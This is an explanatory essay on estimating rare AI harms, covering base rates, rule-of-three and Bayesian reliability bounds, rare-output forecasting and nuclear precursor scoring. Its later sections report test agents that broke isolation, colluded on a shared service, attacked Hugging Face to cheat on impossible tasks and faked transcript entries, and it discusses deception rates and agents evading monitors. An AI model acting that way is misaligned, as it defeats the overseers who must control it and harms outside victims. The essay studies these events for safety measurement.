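Developers have published a few rates from ordinary use. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that comes to 1.2 million people. It estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and that the estimates might change.

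In January 2026 Anthropic's researchers reported using automated classifiers to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might undermine a user's own judgement. They found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in roughly one conversation in 1,300. OpenAI has also published rates of misbehaviour by its models. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported deception in 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses, compared with 4.8% for o3, on conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic. Its later work on forecasting included a rate for calculator hacking.

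These figures are base rates, unlike the AI Incident Database's count of 362 incidents. But they use three different units (people per week, conversations and responses), so nobody can put them on one scale. They also measure different things. The suicide figure measures how many distressed people talk to ChatGPT. A developer needs that number for prevalence weighting, but it would be much the same if every reply were perfect. Anthropic's figure measures the potential to mislead, whether or not anyone acted as a result.

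False alarms distort these rates too, as they do with rare jailbreaks. If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged just 0.1% of users each week, two thirds of the 0.15% would be false alarms. It could also miss people who express their intentions indirectly, which would make the true figure higher. Sample size is a smaller problem, since 1.5 million conversations give a precise estimate of whatever the classifier detects. To find out how well that matches what people care about, experts need to read a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations.

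OpenAI's deception figures are more useful for comparing the two models than for estimating how often either one deceives. If the monitor had the same error rates on both models, its mistakes would partly cancel, and a fall from 4.8% to 2.1% would be fairly good evidence of improvement. But a monitor's error rates can differ between models, as the judges' did in the red-teaming studies, and a newer model may also write down less of the reasoning that the monitor reads.

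### Logs in a few hands

The hopeful argument is that AI developers already have the records that cybersecurity lacked. Cyberattacks hit hundreds of thousands of organisations, each with its own incomplete records. Attackers don't report what they do, so CIRCIA requires victims to report attacks, though they may not know that anything happened. When an AI agent is the attacker, its developer often has a record of what it did. Services Australia did not know about the Medicare breach until OpenAI told it, and OpenAI could find the breach two months later because it had kept the logs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described working through "petabytes of agent activity logs" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*). Developers could use those logs to count both incidents and total tasks.

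This is an advantage, and it covers the part of the problem that Santoro considers hardest. It has the same limits as an AI version of EPSS would, since a developer's logs don't cover open-weight models or what happens after a conversation. But when agents act on outside systems, the logs often include the harmful act itself, so break-ins by agents are a much better candidate for a proper base rate than harms such as bad medical advice.

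The same few companies decide what counts as an incident, when to look for one and what to publish. OpenAI told an Australian inquiry that it found the Australian breaches while reviewing its training incidents after the attack on Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company is now searching tests back to November 2025. The number of known incidents will rise because OpenAI is looking harder. At the same hearing, OpenAI apologised, promised to notify affected parties immediately in future, and supported compulsory reporting of breaches.

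On the evidence so far, the reply is stronger, since developers chose when and how to release most of the public figures. But the obstacle is much smaller than the one cybersecurity faced, because the data already exist. A legislator would only have to require a few extra details with each incident report: how many tasks the company's agents carried out in the period, how many of those tasks anyone checked, and how the company found the incident. The definitions would take some negotiation, and companies might object to revealing how much people use their products, but a regulator could keep the raw figures confidential and publish only the rates.

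Outsiders could also estimate how many incidents a company misses, using a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose a company finds 80 serious incidents in a set of logs, an independent evaluator finds 60 in the same logs, and 40 appear on both lists. The company caught 40 of the evaluator's 60, or two thirds. If it caught the same share of all incidents, there were about 120, and it missed 40. The estimate will be too low if some incidents are hard for everyone to spot, for example because an agent hid what it did. It would still give a rough figure for the share of incidents that get reported, which an incident count alone does not provide.

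## What a record of zero failures can show

An evaluator can estimate how many incidents a company missed only if somebody has found a few. For some of the most feared AI harms, such as a model helping someone make and release an engineered pathogen, there may be no known case. A count of zero is still evidence, and its strength depends on how many opportunities the harm has had to occur.

Let p be the probability that a system fails in a single trial, which could be a test or a real use. As with repeated jailbreak attempts, the chance that n independent trials contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. An upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run becomes implausible. By the usual 95% standard, that means a chance of 5%:

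(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, n trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The rule gives only an upper bound, so the true rate could be far below 3/n or even zero.

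If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the ceiling on its failure rate is 0.0003. The clean record is therefore consistent with anywhere from zero to 300,000 expected failures over a billion uses. Lowering the ceiling to one expected failure in a billion uses would take three billion tests without a failure, so a developer who relies on testing alone would have to test the model three times as much as people will use it.

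### Miles and flight hours

Other industries met this problem long before AI developers did. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they kill no more people than human drivers do. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Treating each mile as a trial gives:

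n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance, with no fatal accidents. One death would raise that distance to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet.

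It takes far fewer miles to compare rates of more common harms. Police reports record about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a self-driving system injures people no more often than human drivers do. Waymo's study covered 56.7 million miles, which is more than enough to compare injury rates. But even if nobody had died over that distance, the record would rule out only death rates above 5.3 per 100 million miles, almost five times the human average.

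Aviation software has to meet a stricter standard. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it failed. Waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

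Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the requirement is not excessive. Even at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over its first six recorded bug fixes. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation standard, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause one. In data from some large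 systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

Very reliable software exists. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned how reliable those switches were by using many copies of them, which doesn't help someone deciding whether to release a new system.

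Aviation certifiers could not verify the number, so they settled for software guidelines that set no numerical limit on errors and instead describe good practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini think these fall far short of the assurance needed. In the terms used for cybersecurity, they are an activity proxy. The general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it includes the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

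Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that can be tested much faster than they are used. A system that receives one input a day, but can be tested on each in a tenth of a second, would need only about 1.3 years of testing. AI developers have a similar advantage, because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once and get through a billion short prompts far faster than a car can drive a billion miles. But a grader also has to judge each response. If a billion responses were harmless, a grader with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would still flag a million of them for people to check.

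### How AI breaks the assumptions

These bounds assume that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the same program can seem reliable to one user and unreliable to another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one setting to another. AI tests may not be a fair sample, because testers write many of their own prompts, users bring new kinds of work as models improve, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

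The trials also have to be independent. If a tester writes 100 scenarios, with 100 wordings of each, and all wordings of a scenario pass or fail together, then 10,000 clean results amount to only 100 trials. The ceiling on the failure rate is then about 3% instead of 0.03%.

The system also has to stay the same while the record accumulates. Butler and Finelli's calculation uses a constant p, and they warn that a changing p would require even more testing. AI developers often change the model, its instructions and the tools it can use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that running the new version for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to be confident it hasn't. A strict tester would therefore restart the failure-free record after each update.

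The bound does not hold for deliberate attacks, because the p in the rule of three is an average over uses that assumes prompts are chosen at random. Suppose one prompt in ten billion gets past a model's safeguards. A billion ordinary uses will probably include no failures, but an attacker who finds that prompt can use it every day and pass it on to others. A clean record therefore limits the rate of accidents but provides very little evidence about attacks. The number of hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak is a better guide to those.

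The 3/n ceiling on the failure rate p also holds only if graders notice every failure. If they notice only half, the chance of recording a failure in each trial is p/2, and the ceiling doubles to 6/n. An agent that hides what it did could raise the ceiling much further.

### What prior knowledge buys

The rule of three uses only the test record, but an assessor usually knows something else about the system. With Bayesian statistics, the assessor can include that knowledge in a prior, a probability distribution that describes their beliefs about p before testing, and then update it with the results.

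Littlewood and Strigini did this for an assessor who starts with no view at all. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 0.1% chance of running another million. Drawing a stronger conclusion requires a stronger prior belief that the system is reliable. For example, an assessor who wants to claim a median of a million hours to the next failure after 1,000 hours of testing essentially has to believe that figure before testing starts.

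Few assessors can defend a complete prior, so conservative Bayesian inference requires only the parts they can defend. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives two examples. An assessor might be 80% confident that a robot in a certain state will never fail catastrophically, or 90% confident that the probability of such a failure is below 0.001. Infinitely many priors fit either statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

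Take an assessor who has confidence θ that failure is impossible and no other beliefs about p. To test the claim that p is no higher than some limit b, the most pessimistic prior puts all the remaining probability just above b. That is where the claim is false but a clean record is still as likely as possible. After n clean trials, the assessor's confidence in the claim is:

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n)

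Setting this to 95% and solving for b gives the following limits:

| Prior confidence that failure is impossible | 95% limit after n clean tests | After 10,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1/n | 0.00051 |
| 50% | 2.9/n | 0.00029 |
| 80% | 1.6/n | 0.00016 |
| 90% | 0.75/n | 0.000075 |

An assessor who was already 90% sure that the system could never fail gets an upper limit on the failure rate that is still a quarter of the one the rule of three gives someone who assumed nothing. An assessor who was only 10% sure gets a higher limit than the rule of three gives.

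Clean tests help even less with the claim that there will be no failure in the next billion uses. In a bad case, the model fails on average once in 100 million uses. It would almost certainly pass 10,000 tests and then fail about ten times in a billion uses. The tests can't distinguish it from a model that never fails, so an assessor who was 80% confident before the tests is still only about 80% confident after them.

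The method can handle tests that aren't independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), the assessor states how confident they are that the results are correlated, and the calculation again finds the worst case. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that whether a prior is conservative depends on the claim and the observations as well as the assessor's beliefs, so the assessor has to find the worst case separately for each claim.

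The main drawback is that somebody has to justify the 80%. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a good development method would usually be enough to justify it. For AI, the best justification may be that the model is unable to cause the harm. If a model can't carry out an essential step in making a pathogen, tests of its abilities can reveal that in far fewer than a billion trials. But this justification gets weaker as models become more capable, and Anthropic's changes to its weapons thresholds show how much can depend on the definition of "able".

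### Forecasting from the worst test queries

These calculations treat every passed test alike, although some passes are closer to failure than others. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it might refuse a request 9,999 times and answer it once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Each failed jailbreak then yields a probability instead of a zero.

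Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger sample will probably include worse ones. To forecast how much worse, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that the highest values in a large sample will tend towards one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, under which the top scores follow a straight line:

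ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. The share for the worst of n queries is 1/n, so the forecast score is −(ln n + b)/a, which they convert back into a probability.

In effect, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of the worst probability by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm has gone from −6 to −4, a reduction of a third in magnitude. Reducing it by another third gives a probability of about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000, and one more such reduction gives 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. A developer could forecast this from 1,000 tests in which the model never misbehaved.

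Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried this on requests for dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological topics. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. The researchers fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries, used it to forecast the worst score among up to 90,000 others, and compared the forecast with the actual worst score. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

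| What they forecast | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | about 50-fold | about 250-fold |
| How often queries exceed a set probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one bad response | about 20-fold | about 300-fold |

The last row covers forecasts for up to 500,000 queries from a test of 1,000. The new method was clearly better than the bell-curve baseline, underestimating the worst query 34% of the time rather than 72%, but a 50-fold error is still large. Its forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the 50-fold error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

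Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole responses and checked them for a key term. The typical error was only about 1.5-fold for samples of up to 10,000 queries. The researchers also forecast how often a model would pick the power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts. Those forecasts were accurate too, though picking an answer is very different from taking the action.

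The method can warn a developer before the first failure, which a count of clean tests can't do. But it still relies on two of the assumptions that AI breaks, that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones and that attackers don't adapt to the model's responses. It also needs a few queries with a measurable chance of failure. If every response to every query is harmless, there are no scores to fit the line to.

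The researchers suggest that forecasting for billions of queries would need "only slightly more extrapolation", which seems too optimistic. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating across six powers of ten, and they tested the method across three at most. When they used the forecasts to guide red-teaming, they also found that the method tended to overestimate and that the error grew with the length of the forecast.

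### Estimating one-in-a-billion outputs

Another line of research looks for the rare output inside the model. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines the problem as estimating how likely a model is to produce a particular output, given a specified distribution of inputs. If that probability is well below 1/n, a sample of n inputs almost never contains an example of the output, so it can't distinguish a probability of one in 10 billion from one in 100 billion billion.

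One approach searches for inputs that trigger the output and then corrects for how rarely they would occur. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this search often finds nothing when the output is very rare, so the estimate is zero. Another approach records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts and recombines the parts across records, turning n records into n² artificial ones. This method treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be, and tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

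Parulekar and Liu developed a third approach that breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. If an internal state has a one-in-ten chance of passing each of nine thresholds on the way to the output, its chance of passing all nine is one in a billion. At each threshold, their program discards the states that fall short, copies the others and varies the copies slightly, so it doesn't have to run until a one-in-a-billion event happens by chance.

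They tested it on outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat the recombination method on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombination could do better because it erred on the high side, which someone checking for a catastrophe might reasonably prefer.

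The tested models had one, two or four layers, far fewer than any commercial chatbot, and the output was a single token (a word or part of a word). The new method also approximates the model's internal activity, so it may count states that no real input would produce. The method is promising, but nobody could yet use it to certify a large model.

### Which catastrophes these methods could cover

Statistical methods work best when a single response could do the damage, a grader can recognise it, and the developer has a good sample of real use. Examples include a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice to an ordinary user and a coding agent deleting a customer's records, if the developer can run the agent thousands of times in realistic copies of its working environment. Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues could also cover some requests for information about weapons, as long as the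 people asking don't adapt.

Tests can't show much about the risk of a catastrophe that takes months and many steps, because each trial would also have to last months. A model that would cause harm only when given a real opportunity, such as control over a power grid, may pass a test that only simulates one. Users can also retrain open-weight models, creating systems that nobody has tested.

For some catastrophes, the natural trial is the release of a whole new model. Ten releases without a catastrophe give a 95% upper confidence limit of 26% on the risk from the next one. (The 3/n shortcut, which is less accurate for small n, gives 30%.) Littlewood and Strigini have a similar formula for a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. With no prior knowledge, they put the expected chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 11 in 12 after ten successes. Neither figure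 is a sensible forecast of disaster, but ten releases can't show that the risk is much lower. They may show even less if the eleventh model can do things that the first ten couldn't.

One solution Littlewood and Strigini describe is to avoid depending on ultra-reliable software. British nuclear guidelines told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a system that must be more reliable than that needs separate safety mechanisms. Testing can support a claim of that size, because 30,000 trials without a failure would be enough. An AI developer could make the same modest claim for a model's refusals and for a separate monitor that checks its responses.

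If the model and its monitor failed independently, they would fail together once in 100 million trials. But in experiments, separately written programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs, and a monitor trained on much the same data as the model could easily do the same. To prove the combined figure by testing alone, the developer would need 300 million trials without a joint failure.

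## Near misses and risk models for events that have not happened

Nuclear regulators also have to judge the risk of a kind of disaster that has rarely happened. Since 1969, only one accident at an American power reactor has damaged the core, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. One accident is almost useless for judging whether reactors are getting safer, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also counts near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. It scores each near miss by the probability that it would have ended in core damage.

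The method grew out of a dispute about risk models, which break a harm into steps, estimate a probability for each and combine them into an overall probability and severity. WASH-1400, a 1975 government study, did this for reactor accidents, but in 1978 a review committee thought the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the committee wanted regulators to make more use of events at working plants, including precursor events. These are near misses that complete some of the steps on a known path to a serious accident. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) dates the programme's start to the summer of 1979, a few months after Three Mile Island.

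### How the NRC scores an event

The NRC's analysts use event trees. A tree starts with something going wrong, such as a power cut, and branches according to whether each safety system that should respond works or fails. Some paths end with a safe reactor and others with a damaged core. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, and the risk of core damage is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that end with a damaged core.

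To score a real event, analysts set everything that failed to a probability of 1 and leave the rest of the tree as it was. On 6 February 1996, a transformer fault during a storm cut the outside power to the Catawba 2 reactor in South Carolina. Reactors need electricity for cooling even when they are shut down, and for 2 hours and 25 minutes one of the two emergency diesel generators could not supply any. The other one worked. The NRC scored the event at 0.002, or 1 in 500. A much simplified tree with invented probabilities shows how a score like that comes about:

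| Step towards core damage | Did it happen? | Usual probability | Probability in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside power fails | Yes | 0.02 a year | 1 |
| First generator fails | Yes | 0.05 | 1 |
| Second generator fails | No | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cooling stops before power returns | No | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| All four | No | 0.000002 a year | 0.002 |

The risk of core damage by this path is normally two in a million per year. Once the first two steps had happened, only the last two still had to happen for the core to be damaged.

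Some faults come to light before anything has called on the broken equipment. For those, the score is the extra risk that the plant ran while the fault lasted:

score = (yearly risk with the fault − normal yearly risk) × years the fault lasted

If a broken pump raises the risk of core damage from 1 in 100,000 a year to 5 in 100,000, and nobody notices for three months, the score is 1 in 100,000.

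The NRC counts an event as a precursor if its score is at least 1 in 1 million. It calls a precursor important at 1 in 10,000 and significant at 1 in 1,000, and it reports significant precursors to Congress. In 1999 its goal was no more than one significant precursor a year across the industry.

The analysis starts with reports that nuclear plants are legally required to file. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 165 reports for 2024. A first screening removed 141, and analysts examined the other 24. A second analyst checks every evaluation, and the plant's owner has 30 days to dispute the assumptions behind any event that counts as a precursor.

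Analysts also look for faults that overlapped. Suppose a diesel generator fails its monthly test and turns out to have been broken since the previous test, and the plant had taken its other generator out of service for five days in the same month. Neither fault is very alarming alone, but together they left the plant without emergency power for five days. Staff who dealt with them separately could easily miss this.

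### Have the scores held up?

If the scores are right on average, they should add up to roughly the number of accidents. The NRC's list, complete to July 2024, has 28 significant precursors between the start of 1973 and the accident at Three Mile Island. Their scores add up to 0.91 expected accidents, and one accident occurred. The scores for the 21 precursors since then add up to 0.11, and no accidents have occurred.

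That is a good match, but the test is weak. With only one accident, the true expected number could plausibly be anywhere from 0.025 to 5.6, so the scores could be about forty times too high or five times too low. Two events account for 0.7 of the total: a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975 (0.4) and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California in 1978 (0.3). Analysts also scored the events of the 1970s after Three Mile Island, when they knew how such an accident could happen.

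Precursor counts can also be checked against separate risk studies of individual plants. Boiling-water reactors, one of the two main American designs, accounted for a smaller share of precursors than of the fleet, and the plant studies also rated them as generally safer (NRC, 1998). This agreement is only weak support for either result, because both depend on similar models of how a reactor fails.

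The scores cover only the hazards included in the trees. Analysts began to include earthquakes for all faulty equipment in 2018 and high winds in 2020, so a rise in scores around then might reflect the added hazards. A fire has the highest score on the list since 1973, but most of the plant models still leave out fires inside the plant, so analysts have to assess them separately.

A score also does little good unless somebody acts on it. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators brought the reactor under control. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators misread the situation, and the core partly melted. The NRC scored the Davis-Besse event at 1 in 1,000, but only after the Three Mile Island accident. An earlier score that low would not have singled the event out from dozens of others, but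 it would have put the stuck valve on a list of problems to fix at every plant with a similar design.

Precursors give regulators much more data than accidents do. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* counts 63,005 events and conditions reviewed between 1969 and 2005, of which 262 scored above one in a million. Regulators can look for a trend in 262 events, but not in a single accident.

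### The attack on Hugging Face as a precursor

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It is the best-documented AI event that could be scored this way, because OpenAI and the evaluator METR both published long reports on it in August.

OpenAI switched off some of the usual safeguards while testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many had been given tasks that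 turned out to be impossible, and they were looking for a way to cheat.

OpenAI reports that on 8 May an agent with an impossible task tried and failed to reach the internet through a shared service that supplied software packages. Within days, agents were using the service as a message board for each other, and by 26 May some had got online. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the tests, and staff linked it to the message board but advised that the run could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of the service. Staff shut it down, fixed the flaws they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July.

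A scorer would begin by sorting the barriers:

| Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|
| Separation of the agents from one another | Failed in May and again in July |
| Limits on internet access | Failed in May and again in July |
| The models' own restraint | Failed in most cases: of 533 agents already active on the board, over 90% joined the attack |
| OpenAI's monitoring and response | Detected trouble on 27 June and 5 July but did not prevent the attack |
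| Hugging Face's access controls | Failed in part: agents gained administrator-level access to some systems, while other requests were refused |
| Checks on changes to Hugging Face's software | No altered code was merged or released |
| Protection of OpenAI's customer data | Held |

The first two barriers were less independent than they appear, because the agents got around both through one shared service. Nuclear analysts call this a common-cause failure. Multiplying their failure probabilities would underestimate the chance of both failing, as it would for a model and a monitor that fail on the same inputs.

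It is also hard to tell a barrier that held from one that nobody seriously tested. An agent altered a private copy of Hugging Face's code and opened a draft request to add the change. Hugging Face's checks may have been good enough to stop the change, or the agents may have had no reason to push further, since a software release would not have helped them cheat. At OpenAI, agents replaced a trusted file with one of their own. The company found no evidence that any other job had used the replacement, but that could be luck.

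Hugging Face had already suffered real harm. A much worse outcome, such as malicious code spreading to the many companies that download from Hugging Face, would have required at least three more steps. The agents would have had to try to spread the code, the code would have had to pass Hugging Face's checks, and the companies would have had to install it before anyone noticed.

### Probabilities that nobody has

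Nobody can yet give a defensible probability for any of those steps. If each had a probability of 1%, the score would be one in a million, which would barely count as a precursor on the NRC's scale. If each were 50%, the score would be 1 in 8, higher than all but two of the reactor events since 1973. (Core damage and a software attack are different harms, so this compares only how close each event came.) OpenAI or a regulator can't use a range that wide to decide how much to spend on preventing the next such event.

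Under its terms of reference, METR did not examine how well the safeguards worked or how far the break-in went. A scorer would need both to estimate the chance that the remaining barriers would fail. METR also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which a scorer would need to know to estimate the probability of the first remaining step. It left open whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, so nobody knows how often an event like this begins.

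According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had called for broader investigations in which outsiders would establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived anyone or colluded, whether they would have gone further, and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. METR accepts that such an investigation could take weeks or months. Its own team had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, though it describes those agents as often unreliable.

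The records can also be unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained entries that agents had successfully faked. The fakes METR found were small tests, and it could not rule out having missed better ones. NRC analysts have to allow for mistakes in a plant's report, but not for the failed equipment altering its own records.

An AI programme would also need a few agreed outcomes that everyone scores against, equivalent to core damage. Candidates include an agent disabling a hospital's systems and someone or something copying a model's files to a computer outside the developer's control. The programme would need an event tree for each kind of deployment, as the NRC has for each plant. A tree for OpenAI's tests would not fit its commercial products, which have safeguards that the tests lacked in July. OpenAI claims that these safeguards would have flagged the behaviour as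 unsafe.

Estimating the probability of each branch would take failure data for each safeguard. Plants test their diesel generators every month, and a generator doesn't become more likely to fail because another one has. In July, once one agent had found a way past a barrier, it could post the method for hundreds of others. The probability that the barrier would hold fell within hours, so an estimate based on isolated agents would have been far too high.

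The NRC's commissioners insisted that the people who evaluate operating events stay independent of those who license reactors. The AI equivalent would be scorers who don't answer to the team that wants to release the model, and preferably not to the company either.

Even a rough precursor analysis could have been useful before July. The staff who looked at the alert on 27 June had to decide whether the run was doing enough damage to justify stopping it. A precursor analyst would have asked which barriers remained between the tests and an outside victim. Agents had already found a way to communicate and had taken control of a shared service, and agents in earlier runs had reached the internet in May, so the analyst would have found few barriers left. OpenAI admits that leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time, and that some early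 signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings.

Hindsight makes this look easier than it was. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts its staff had investigated that came to nothing. If there were thousands, stopping the tests each time would have been very expensive, and a scoring scheme would have been useful for sorting them.

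*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal view by one of METR's investigators in Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. That may be right, but without a common scale, outsiders can't compare the attack with the break-ins Anthropic disclosed the same month, or tell whether the next warning is larger or smaller.

### Attempted and completed violations

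The failed attempt on 8 May came nine weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A count of attempts would have started to rise that day, even though there was no harm to count until the attack.

Counting attempts makes a change in agents' behavior easier to detect than counting only completed violations. Suppose a company's agents try something forbidden once in every 1,000 tasks, and a guardrail stops 99% of the attempts. Over 100,000 tasks, the company will record about 100 attempts and one completed violation. If a new model tries twice as often, the figures become 200 and two. Chance could easily explain one extra violation, but not 100 extra attempts. The company would need about a hundred times as many tasks to see the change as clearly from completed violations alone.

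In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tried to measure the gap between attempted and completed violations. They gave two open-weight models control of a simulated bank account, with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting larger sums into smaller transfers. The software blocked forbidden transfers in some runs and allowed them in others. On requests involving some arithmetic, Meta's Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of runs and completed one in 41%.

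The researchers conclude that guardrails suppressed nearly half of the unsafe intentions. Their design doesn't support that, because they say the 82% attempted rate comes from runs in which transfers were blocked and the 41% completed rate from runs in which nothing was blocked. A guardrail can't explain failures in runs that had no guardrail. The most likely explanation may be that both rates pool the two kinds of run. There were 50 runs of each kind. If Llama attempted a violation in 41 of each 50, it made 82 attempts in 100 runs, and the 41 in the unblocked runs went through. The completed rate would then be half the attempted rate only because the researchers had blocked transfers in half of the runs.

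On that reading, the experiment still shows that counting only completed violations can miss unsafe behavior. In the blocked runs, that count would have been zero, even though the model tried to break the rules 82% of the time. Testing only its text answers would also have missed this, since Llama never gave an answer that broke the policy when it had no tools. The 82% doesn't show how often current agents misbehave, because Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and the prompts were meant to be difficult.

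A count of blocked attempts by AI agents can be more informative than the Pentagon's count of 36 million malicious emails a day. A developer knows how many tasks its agents carried out, so it can calculate a rate, and it can run the same tasks again after changing the model. The Pentagon had no way to know how many attackers there were or how hard they were trying.

The rate can still mislead because it includes only the attempts that a monitor recognised, and the most important ones may have got past it. If recorded attempts fall from 100 to 50, the agents may have become better behaved or better at avoiding the monitor. A developer can distinguish the two by planting known violations in the logs and checking how many the monitor catches. Attempts also differ in seriousness, which is why the NRC scores near misses as well as counting them.

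### From single events to risk models

A precursor score starts from something that happened. A risk model covers the whole path, including how often it begins, so it can be used for harms that have not yet come close. For crime with AI help, a simple version is:

yearly harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 gangs each attack 50 hospitals a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $1 million of damage with each success. The yearly harm is $100 million. If AI brings in 20% more gangs, lets each one attack 20% more often and raises the success rate to 3%, the harm becomes $216 million. These figures are invented, and in a real model most would come from experts' judgement.

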